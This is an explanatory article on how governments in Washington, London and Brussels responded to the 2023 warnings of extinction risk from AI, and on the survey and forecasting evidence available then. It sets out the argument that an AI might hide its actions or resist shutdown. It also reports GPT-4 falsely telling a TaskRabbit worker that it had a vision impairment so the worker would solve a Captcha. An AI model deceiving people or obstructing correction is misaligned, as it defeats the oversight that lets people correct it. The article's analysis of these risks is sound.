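# How Political Leaders Responded to Warnings of AI Danger in 2023, and Why the Risk Was Hard to Judge

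## The warnings of March to May 2023 and what they asked for

Over ten weeks in the spring of 2023, AI researchers, company heads and campaigners told governments that advanced artificial intelligence might lead to human extinction. They published an open letter, two essays in the press and a one-sentence statement, and one famous scientist left his job to speak freely. Presidents, prime ministers and legislators, few of them with technical training, then had to decide how to judge a danger that nobody had observed and that experts disputed. Some laughed, while others held hearings or met at a summit, and a few wrote laws. By late 2026 they had far more evidence but still disagreed about what to do.

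The immediate cause of the warnings was two releases by the San Francisco company OpenAI. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is a chatbot that writes replies to a user's questions and instructions. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and, by doing so, becomes able to write essays, translate and produce computer code. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, the British investor Ian Hogarth (2023) noted that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth on the bar exam for American lawyers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth. He also wrote that in 2012 one start-up, DeepMind, had raised $23 million to build human-level AI, and that by his count at least eight organisations had raised $20 billion between them in 2023.

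The worry predated 2023. In 2011 Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, called AI the "number one risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. Philosophers and computer scientists had written books and papers on the subject, but politicians had little reason to read them until ChatGPT was released.

### The terms and the argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible loss of humanity's future. AI might bring this about in two ways. One is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave the example of a model meant to find medicines, which researchers showed in 2022 could also generate designs for new biochemical weapons. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against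 human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Existential risk is separate from the present harms of AI already in use, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and disinformation.

Alignment is research that aims to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Its visible results in 2023 were modest. For example, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to decline questions about methods of self-harm that an earlier version of the model had answered. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as GPT-4 in spring 2023. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds human abilities.

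Most of the people who warned of extinction had loss of control in mind, and their argument has four steps:

1. Capability grows. AI systems come to outperform people at most tasks, including planning, persuasion and programming. Hogarth put the growth in training compute over the previous decade at a factor of one hundred million, and larger models had kept turning out more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, later gave further reasons, which Lawfare summarised: companies could use AI to automate AI research and so speed up the next round of progress, and no law of physics keeps machine minds below biological ones.
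2. Nobody can reliably set the goals. Engineers do not write a large model's behaviour line by line. They adjust it on data until its outputs score well, which lets them test what it does without telling them what it will pursue in a new situation. A stated goal can also leave something out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a 2021 lecture that Hogarth retold, imagined the United Nations asking an AGI to remove acid from the oceans, with the precaution that by-products be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The system finds a catalyst that meets every condition and uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.
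3. A capable system with the wrong goals resists correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, has more resources and keeps its goal unaltered. A system that plans well enough to work this out has a reason to hide what it is doing or obstruct a shutdown. The argument needs no malice and no consciousness.
4. People lose control. If the system can out-plan the people trying to stop it, their attempts fail. Extinction follows if it uses up something that people need to live, as in Russell's example, or removes them as an obstacle.

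Some of these steps had more support than others in the spring of 2023. Anyone who had used ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had seen some of the growth in capability. Even people inside the companies accepted that setting goals was difficult. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote on 17 March that "we don't understand how it works". The claim that an AI would resist correction rested mainly on reasoning about what a good planner would do. Hogarth offered one test as an early sign of trouble. Before GPT-4 was released, testers had it ask a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to screen out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote to the testers that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model did deceive a person, but it did so to complete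 a task that people had given it, so the test did not show a model protecting a goal of its own against the people in charge.

Sceptics could reject the argument at different steps. Hogarth thought much of the debate came down to how soon AGI would arrive and whether it would be vastly superhuman or "merely 'human level'". The level of ability matters a good deal for the last step, because people may still be able to switch off a badly behaved system of roughly human ability.

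### Five warnings, in order

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. It became news a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories; by 5 May there were 27,565. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Russell and with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk signed it. The text had leaked before its release, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed, which the institute had to remove.

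The signatories wrote that AI systems of human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". They posed the worst of these as questions: whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The same list included propaganda and the automation of jobs. The body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction" or any probability. In answers to questions two days after the news broke, the institute said it was assuming that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, and that it might be wrong.

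The letter was far more definite about policy. The signatories called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the companies did not do so quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, companies and independent experts were to agree on safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks for synthetic material, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Existing products could stay on the market, and most AI research could continue.

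A legislator who wanted to enact the pause would first have had to define "more powerful than GPT-4", since nobody had done so. The institute suggested a limit on training compute as a stand-in. It admitted that the regulatory work would take longer than six months, but said the pause could help build the political will for it. It cited as a precedent the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA until their 1975 Asilomar conference set rules for the work.

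Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI, whose executive director, Soares, did sign. In TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky argued that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die, and he thought solving alignment might take decades. He therefore asked governments for an indefinite worldwide halt, with no exemption for militaries. He wanted them to shut down the large computing clusters, cap the compute anyone could use for training, lower that cap over time, and track the specialised chips. He also wanted states to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at the risk of war.

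Yudkowsky was more certain of disaster than anyone else in this group. In *DoomsdAI*, a later profile in DT Next, the writer recalled Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. That forecast still depends on someone building superintelligence. He and Soares made the same prediction in a later book but, as Ethics Unwrapped noted, called the situation "not hopeless", because superintelligence did not exist yet and people could still prevent it. So drastic a policy looks reasonable to them because they think death is nearly certain if superintelligence is built and that people can still avoid building it. A reader who put the danger at one in twenty would judge a war over a data centre very differently.

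Hogarth's essay appeared in the Financial Times on 13 April. He wrote as an insider who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and he had signed the pause letter. At a dinner in February, a prominent researcher had told him that AGI was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth noted that not everyone agreed and that estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He argued that what he called God-like AI could escape human control and destroy the human race, and that the companies racing to build it did not know how to do so safely. In 2021 he and a co-author had found fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main companies. These researchers made up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's.

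He drew a comparison with the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists had calculated beforehand that the bomb would almost certainly not set fire to the atmosphere, but nobody could do an equivalent calculation for a large language model. The comparison supports caution but no particular estimate of the danger, because the science of AI was too immature to either rule out a catastrophe or predict one.

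His requests suited a parliament better than Yudkowsky's did. He wanted legislators to question AI company leaders under oath about their timelines, demand the full record of security problems found in testing, and bring in independent experts to cross-examine the leaders. He wanted governments to use the rest of 2023 to regulate access to the most advanced chips. In the longer run, he wanted to confine work on God-like AI to one highly secure facility modeled on CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva, and to make all other attempts illegal until someone could prove such a system safe. He suggested that narrower AI products could go through something like the approval process for new drugs.

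Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. He was 75, was nicknamed the "godfather of AI", and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. In a tweet quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He also told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, that at his age it was time to retire.

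The news carried weight because Hinton had changed his mind. He had long thought computer models weaker than the human brain, but Fortune (2023) reported that he now believed they were very close to human intelligence and would go well beyond it. He was still far less certain than Yudkowsky. When CBS asked him in March about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Days after leaving, he warned a conference of a relatively imminent "existential threat", MIT Sloan reported. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he answered "maybe" when asked whether people could keep smarter machines benevolent, then added, "But maybe not."

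Hinton warned of several kinds of danger, which left listeners some choice about which to focus on. He talked about present harms and misuse, including a flood of fake text and pictures, the effect on jobs, and the difficulty of stopping "bad actors", a difficulty that The Daily Star emphasised in *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google*. He also talked about machines that learn to manipulate people, which is closer to loss of control. He proposed no programme for governments and doubted that anyone could limit the development of AI at all.

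On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit for research and advocacy, published the extinction statement. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence format because more people could agree to it than to a long letter. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with over 100 other professors of AI and the heads of the three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Critics soon objected that the companies stood to gain from talk of extinction and that it drew attention away from present harms.

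The sentence contains no probability, no date and no description of how AI would cause the harm. Someone who feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could therefore sign it alongside someone who feared a disobedient superintelligence. It calls for the risk to be given priority but includes no policy, so governments had to work out for themselves what giving it priority would involve.

### How far the requests differed

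To endorse the extinction statement, a leader needs to believe only that the risk is real and large enough to deserve serious attention. A leader who doubts all four steps of the loss-of-control argument without dismissing them can still endorse it. So can a leader who rejects those steps outright but thinks misuse of AI poses such a risk.

To support the pause letter, the same leader would also have to believe that the next round of training might already be dangerous, that six months would be long enough to be useful, and that officials could write and enforce a ban if the companies refused. To support the TIME op-ed, the leader would have to be nearly certain about all four steps, and confident that rival powers would join a halt or submit to one under threat of force. Hogarth's proposals are harder to place on this scale. His hearings required almost no prior belief, since their purpose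 was to find out, while his single international laboratory would have meant closing or absorbing some of the most valuable companies in the world.

The signatories treated the letter and the statement as separate requests. Bengio signed both. Bill Gates did not sign the letter, saying he did not think that asking one particular group to pause would solve the challenges, but he signed the statement eight weeks later. Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and he also signed the statement. A head of government could likewise repeat the 30 May statement in good faith and fund safety research while letting every training run continue.

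## First reactions in Washington, London and Brussels, March to May 2023

The United States government gave one of its first public replies on 30 March 2023, a day after the pause letter became news and TIME published Yudkowsky's op-ed. Peter Doocy, a Fox News correspondent, raised both at the daily briefing held by Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary.

Doocy first asked about the letter. He said a thousand of "the world's smartest people" were warning of profound risks to society and humanity and wanted the government to regulate AI, and he asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre answered that the administration had already addressed a number of the challenges raised in the letter in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a cohesive approach to AI, and that she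 had nothing to announce.

He then said that an expert had written in the op-ed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was "quite something". "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She again cited the process and the Blueprint. When he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said that the administration was "taking this very seriously", and after more laughter she thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for moving to "a little more serious topic" and asked about an American journalist whom Russia had detained.

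The laughter is weak evidence of what the administration believed, because Doocy had phrased the question as a joke and the reporters laughed too. He had also left out Yudkowsky's condition that somebody first builds a superhuman AI, though Fox News included it in its own report. Without that condition, Yudkowsky seemed to be predicting death from AI research in general. The question about self-awareness moved further from his argument, since a system does not have to be conscious to escape human control. Jean-Pierre answered a quotation from the op-ed with "We have seen the letter", so the letter's request for a six-month pause and the op-ed's request for an indefinite worldwide halt received the same reply.

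In that reply, Jean-Pierre deflected to existing policy, mentioning the comprehensive process five times and the Blueprint three times. Over the following weeks, Biden withheld judgement, while a group of European legislators accepted the concern but rejected the remedy. Whether Jean-Pierre's answer was adequate depends on what the existing policy contained.

### What the Blueprint covered

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a white paper that came out the month before ChatGPT. It has five principles:

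- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- They should respect people's privacy and give them a say over their data.
- People should know when a system is in use and how it affects a decision about them.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human being who can put a mistake right.

*Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), the officials' launch announcement on the White House website, listed older Americans who had lost health benefits after a change to an algorithm, a student wrongly accused of cheating by a video monitoring system, and fathers wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. It also mentioned Black patients who missed out on a kidney transplant after an AI system underestimated their risk of kidney disease. These are all present harms, in which an institution uses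 a system to make a wrong or unfair decision about somebody.

None of the five principles deals with loss of control, most likely because the office had set out to protect civil rights and democratic values. It spent a year asking the public about "algorithmic and data-driven harms", and heard from people including workers, high school students, business associations and community activists. The safety principle, which comes closest to the concerns of the pause letter, covers testing before deployment, independent evaluation and the possibility of "removing a system from use". Removal is a good remedy for a faulty hiring tool because its owner can switch it off, but in a loss-of-control scenario the owner can no longer do so. Opting out is limited in the same way, since it protects a patient or a job applicant from one system's decision but would not protect anyone from a system that has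 escaped control.

Jean-Pierre was therefore right about part of the letter. Its signatories had asked for outside audits, which are similar to the independent evaluation in the Blueprint. But the Blueprint did not address halting the training of larger models, and the office had stated on the second page that the document was "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Jean-Pierre did not answer Doocy's question, "But is it?", and citing the Blueprint committed the administration to nothing new.

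The comprehensive process included some specific plans. On the day of the briefing, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the same office, gave a speech on the administration's approach (Ambrose 2023, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*). She announced a resource centre for trustworthy AI, built on a risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had released earlier that year. She also said that the administration wanted to create a National AI Research Resource, which would offer shared computing power and data to researchers, because "deep-pocketed companies" were driving the leading work and too few people could do advanced AI research. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted to cap the computing power available to everyone.

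### Biden's answer and the meeting with company heads

On 4 April Biden met his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to discuss AI. A reporter asked whether he thought AI was dangerous. *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023) records his whole answer, "It remains to be seen. It could be," and shows that the next question was about the indictment of Donald Trump.

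Biden suspended judgement, which was defensible in the spring of 2023. He acknowledged that AI might be dangerous, a possibility Jean-Pierre had avoided addressing. But the reporter had not specified a danger, so his answer could apply to anything from damage to teenagers' self-image to the end of humanity. It also didn't indicate what to do in the meantime, since an undecided president could reasonably hold the technology back until he knew more or allow it until someone found a problem.

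In his prepared remarks, Biden said that AI could help with disease and climate change but carried potential risks to society, the economy and national security. In his view, technology companies had a responsibility "to make sure their products are safe before making them public". He offered this as an opinion and did not ask Congress to make companies prove safety before every release. The legislation he asked for would have strictly limited the personal data that companies collect, banned advertising targeted at children and required companies to put health and safety first. He was drawing on the example of social media, where he thought the country had acted too late to protect young people's mental health. The responsibility he described applied when a product was released, whereas the signatories of the pause letter wanted companies to stop earlier, before they trained the next model.

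The council then met him in private, so the public record does not show whether any of the scientists raised loss of control. In that day's Associated Press report, *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe for individuals*, Miller (2023) noted that the Blueprint contained no specific enforcement actions and contrasted the American approach with the rules European legislators were negotiating.

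The administration gave the subject far more attention a month later, on 4 May, when Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four companies at the White House: Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The president's chief of staff, his national security adviser, his chief economic adviser and the commerce secretary also attended. In the New York Times report *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*, McCabe called the meeting the administration's most visible effort to confront the rising calls for regulation.

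Biden stopped by the meeting and told the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger", according to the Associated Press' *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*. The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have 'moral duty' on AI* also quotes his hope that they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed to protect society". He had earlier said that the danger remained to be seen. He now called it enormous, but still did not say what it was. He was also asking for advice from people whose companies would be affected by the result. The official list of participants includes no academic researcher and no signatory of the pause letter. Two of the executives, Altman and Amodei, signed the extinction statement less than four weeks later.

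In its readout, the White House (2023) mentioned "current and potential" risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Officials and executives had discussed openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate whether the systems are safe and work as intended, and how to protect them from attackers. Evaluation is relevant to loss of control because a test before release might reveal a model that deceives its makers. The readout does not mention extinction or a pause, and the only commitment it records from the four companies is to "continue engaging with the Administration". Afterwards Harris said the private sector had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make its products safe. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client briefing *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023), interpreted this and other signals as openness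 to further regulation.

The Benton Institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* listed three promises the administration itself made that day. The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other developers would open their systems to public testing at DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention. The budget office would publish draft rules on the government's use of AI. Letting outsiders try to break the models was a small step towards the independent scrutiny that the pause letter's signatories had asked for, though the test was voluntary and dealt with existing systems.

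### London: high impact but low probability

The British government set out its position in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or formal statement of policy that usually comes before legislation. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented it to Parliament on 29 March, the day the pause letter became news. The government had written it before anyone asked about the pause, but it does mention existential risk, unlike the principles in the American Blueprint.

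The mention comes in a box about a proposed "central risk function", a team inside government that would monitor dangers too broad for any one regulator. Ministers wrote that the team would cover "high impact but low probability" risks, and gave two examples: an existential threat from artificial general intelligence, and dangers that AI might create for biosecurity. In the next paragraph they explained that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk" and not intervening in every case.

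Ministers gave no figure for "low" and cited nothing there to support it. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a one-in-a-thousand chance are both low, but in a world of eight billion people the expected loss is 8,000 lives in the first case and eight million in the second. Those losses would justify very different budgets. Elsewhere in the white paper, ministers discussed foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and acknowledged that researchers had no consensus on "the risks they pose or even the extent of their capabilities". It is hard to see how a government that accepted this could have known that the probability was low. The phrase containing "low" is in quotation marks in the original, so officials may have borrowed a standard risk-management category without meaning it as an estimate.

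The policy was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers gave the example of a chatbot, which poses a much higher risk when it gives medical advice than when it summarises a long article. They set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, were asked to apply these in their own fields, as the medicines regulator was already doing for software in medical devices. The principles would have no legal force at first, but regulators might later get a duty to "have due regard" to them if the voluntary arrangement fell short and Parliament had time.

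This plan suits harms that occur in a particular industry, but a frontier model in training does not belong to one. Ministers acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to fall within "the remit of any single regulator", and that many regulators lacked expertise in AI. But they called it "premature" to take specific action on such models, saying it could stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. They did suggest one measure that might apply before a model had any users, which was to make companies report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They put the idea to consultation without promising to adopt it.

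A white paper commits a government to more than a press briefing does. Ministers had now said in an official document that the state should monitor existential risk from AI, and had proposed a team to do so. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a response welcoming the proposal but warning that regulators would need enough money to do their part. Like Jean-Pierre, though, the ministers relied on existing institutions, and they had postponed any decision about the most powerful models. This was still the published policy when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of AI companies in Downing Street on 24 May.

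### Brussels: the concern without the remedy

The European Union had already been drafting a law, the AI Act, for nearly two years. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, with the strictest duties for uses such as screening job applicants. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published their own open letter. They included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the co-rapporteurs steering the bill through Parliament, and negotiators for five political groups ranging from the Greens to the conservatives.

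The MEPs wrote that they had taken note of the pause letter's call for a six-month moratorium and shared some of the letter's concerns, "even while we disagree with some of its more alarmist statements", though they did not say which. They agreed with the letter's "core message", which in their version was that AI needed "significant political attention" and did not include the request for a halt.

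Tudorache was blunter when he spoke for himself. Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech* quotes him describing the call for a pause as "unnecessarily alarmist", but also as "another signal we need to focus serious political attention on the issue". TNW, a technology news site, attributed "unnecessarily alarmist" to all twelve, but their joint text is milder.

The MEPs offered more than the other politicians who replied that spring. They said they were determined to add rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" to the AI Act, so that the law would no longer cover only particular uses. They asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit to agree on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI, and they wanted officials on the EU–US Trade and Technology Council to draft a preliminary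 agenda at their next meeting. They also urged companies to keep control of how their AI systems developed. This last appeal carried no penalty, but it shows that they had read the pause letter as a warning about control as well as about present harms.

The twelve members were drafting the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, but they could not bind the Parliament, the Commission or the member states. Anyone could later check whether that version contained the rules they had promised.

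### Italy blocks ChatGPT

While these politicians wrote and spoke, Italy's data protection authority restricted an AI product. On 30 March, the same day as the White House briefing, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, which blocked ChatGPT there. Liguori and Foco (2023) recorded the order, Decision No. 112, in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. DW's *ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT.

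The Italian Data Protection Authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, not the risk of extinction. ChatGPT had suffered a data breach in March. In its press release, *Artificial intelligence*, the regulator complained that OpenAI was collecting personal data illegally and had no system for checking the age of minors. *Italy*, a note from the legal information service DataGuidance, added that the company gave users no information about how it handled their data. The regulator said the block would last "until ChatGPT respects privacy", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023). France and Spain opened investigations on similar grounds.

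The regulator could move fast because EU data protection law already gave it the power to limit processing, and because it could check the alleged violations, such as whether a company verified its users' ages. Nobody had a comparable power over training runs, or a comparable test for whether a future model would escape control. The Italian order took ChatGPT away from Italian users but left OpenAI free to train a stronger model in the United States. This was almost the reverse of what the pause letter's signatories had wanted, which was to stop work on ChatGPT's successors and leave ChatGPT on the market.

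### What became of the pause request

The MEPs came closest to a reasoned refusal of the pause. They objected that the letter was partly alarmist, which is a criticism of how its signatories had described the danger. That objection does not address whether a six-month halt could have been enforced, or whether it would have helped if the danger was real.

The White House did not explain its position on the call for a moratorium. When Fox News asked for the administration's view, Jean-Pierre referred the reporters to the National Security Council, which advises the president on security and foreign policy. More than 24 hours later, the council had not commented. Officials may have discussed a pause in private, but neither the briefing transcript nor the readout of 4 May shows them considering one. British ministers had written that early rules could stifle innovation. That concern would apply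 even more strongly to a pause, but they had raised it about regulation in general, before the public argument began.

Some of this silence is easy to excuse, because on 30 March the letter had been public for a day and its signatories had put their request to the companies first. On 4 May the administration had the chief executives of four of those companies in the Roosevelt Room, an obvious opportunity to ask whether they would stop. The readout mentions no such request, and Altman had not promised a halt when he appeared before a Senate committee twelve days later.

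By then, a moratorium also had supporters whose reasons did not depend on a belief in superintelligence. On the day of the meeting, Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, urged Biden to call for a halt to the deployment of new generative AI until Congress had a strong regulatory framework in place, Common Dreams reported. His proposal would have given legal force to Biden's view that products should be safe before they reach the public. It would still have let companies train any model they did not release.

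If a government had publicly refused and given its reasons, the signatories would have learned which of their assumptions it rejected. It might have doubted that the next generation of models could be dangerous, that six months was long enough to make them safer, or that officials could enforce a ban on companies at home while rivals abroad carried on. Better evidence might have persuaded a government that doubted the danger, but one worried about enforcement would have needed a treaty or a way to inspect data centres.

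## What evidence a government could consult in 2023

A government that doubted the danger and wanted better evidence had little to read in mid-2023. An adviser could have given ministers a survey of AI researchers, the results of a forecasting tournament, and OpenAI's own account of how it had tested GPT-4. Researchers were also arguing about whether AI models gain new abilities suddenly, which would give governments less warning. None of this evidence measured the chance of extinction, and nobody knew how to measure it.

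### What AI researchers thought

The survey came from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the project contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Between June and August 2022, 738 of them replied, a response rate of 17%. Writers at the New York Times, Bloomberg and The Economist cited the results in 2023.

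AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. It defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the worst outcome, the mean was 14% and the median was 5%, so at least half of the respondents gave it 5% or more.

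The median answer was 5%, but 25% of respondents put the chance at zero and 48% put it at 10% or higher. A minister who heard only the median might have thought that the profession broadly agreed on a modest risk. The estimates were also conditional on somebody building the machines, so a respondent who doubted that anyone ever would could still have answered 5%. The researchers as a group thought there was an even chance that somebody would build them by 2059.

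"Extremely bad" is vague, and a respondent might have had a permanent dictatorship in mind, so AI Impacts put more direct questions to randomly chosen subsets. One group of 149 people estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median was 5%. A second group of 162 estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. Their median was 10%, although the second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggested that the result might be noise, or that people find a specific story more believable than a general one. In either case, a government could not have put much weight on the difference between 5% and 10%.

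The other obvious weakness was that 83% of those asked never replied. If people who worry about AI are more willing to fill in a long survey about its future, the answers will overstate how worried the profession is, and a larger sample recruited in the same way will repeat the error. At the extreme, if everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero, the true median would have been zero.

Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, mostly with data from the next round of the survey. The invitations did not mention risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. She accepted that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to respond, but only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines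 particularly interested them. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given those effects little or very little thought, so people who were already worried cannot have produced the headline figure by themselves. But it also makes the 5% less impressive as expert opinion, because people who had barely considered the subject gave the same number.

Small changes in wording could also change the answers greatly. In the 2023 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the date was 2116. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the survey's extinction question tilted the discussion towards apocalypse. Grace has pointed out that half of the respondents were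 asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. She also conceded that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

The survey answers that did not involve probabilities were probably more useful to a government. AI Impacts showed respondents Stuart Russell's summary of the second and third steps of the loss-of-control argument, which concern badly specified goals and resistance to correction. 4% said this was not a real problem, and 58% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But 40% said working on it today was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 27% said it was more valuable. Most of these researchers accepted that the problem was real, but far fewer thought it urgent. Even so, 69%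 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

AI Impacts has repeated the survey twice since then. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covers the October 2023 round, for which AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presented the findings. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

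| Survey carried out | Respondents analysed | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The split persisted in the 2023 and 2024 rounds. In 2023, the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). For 2024, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, gave a mean of 18%, with about half of respondents putting the risk at 10% or more.

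The doubling of the median in 2024 may reflect a small change of opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if nearly half of a group already answers 10% or more, a few more people doing so can raise the median from 5% to 10%. The response rate had also fallen. Portfolio added that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names.

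### What forecasters thought

Researchers who build AI systems are not necessarily good at predicting how those systems will affect the world. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, tried to address this by bringing together two kinds of forecaster. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the resulting tournament, which involved 169 people and ran from June to October 2022. Some participants were experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on world events. The institute published the results in July 2023.

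*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the institute mixed the two groups. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts.

The institute could not reward correct forecasts of extinction by 2100 because the outcome would be known too late, and if extinction occurred, nobody would be alive to receive a prize. It instead offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled sooner and for predicting other participants' answers. It also rewarded participants for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

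The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, a narrower outcome than the "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts question, which also had no deadline. Experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while superforecasters gave about 2%.

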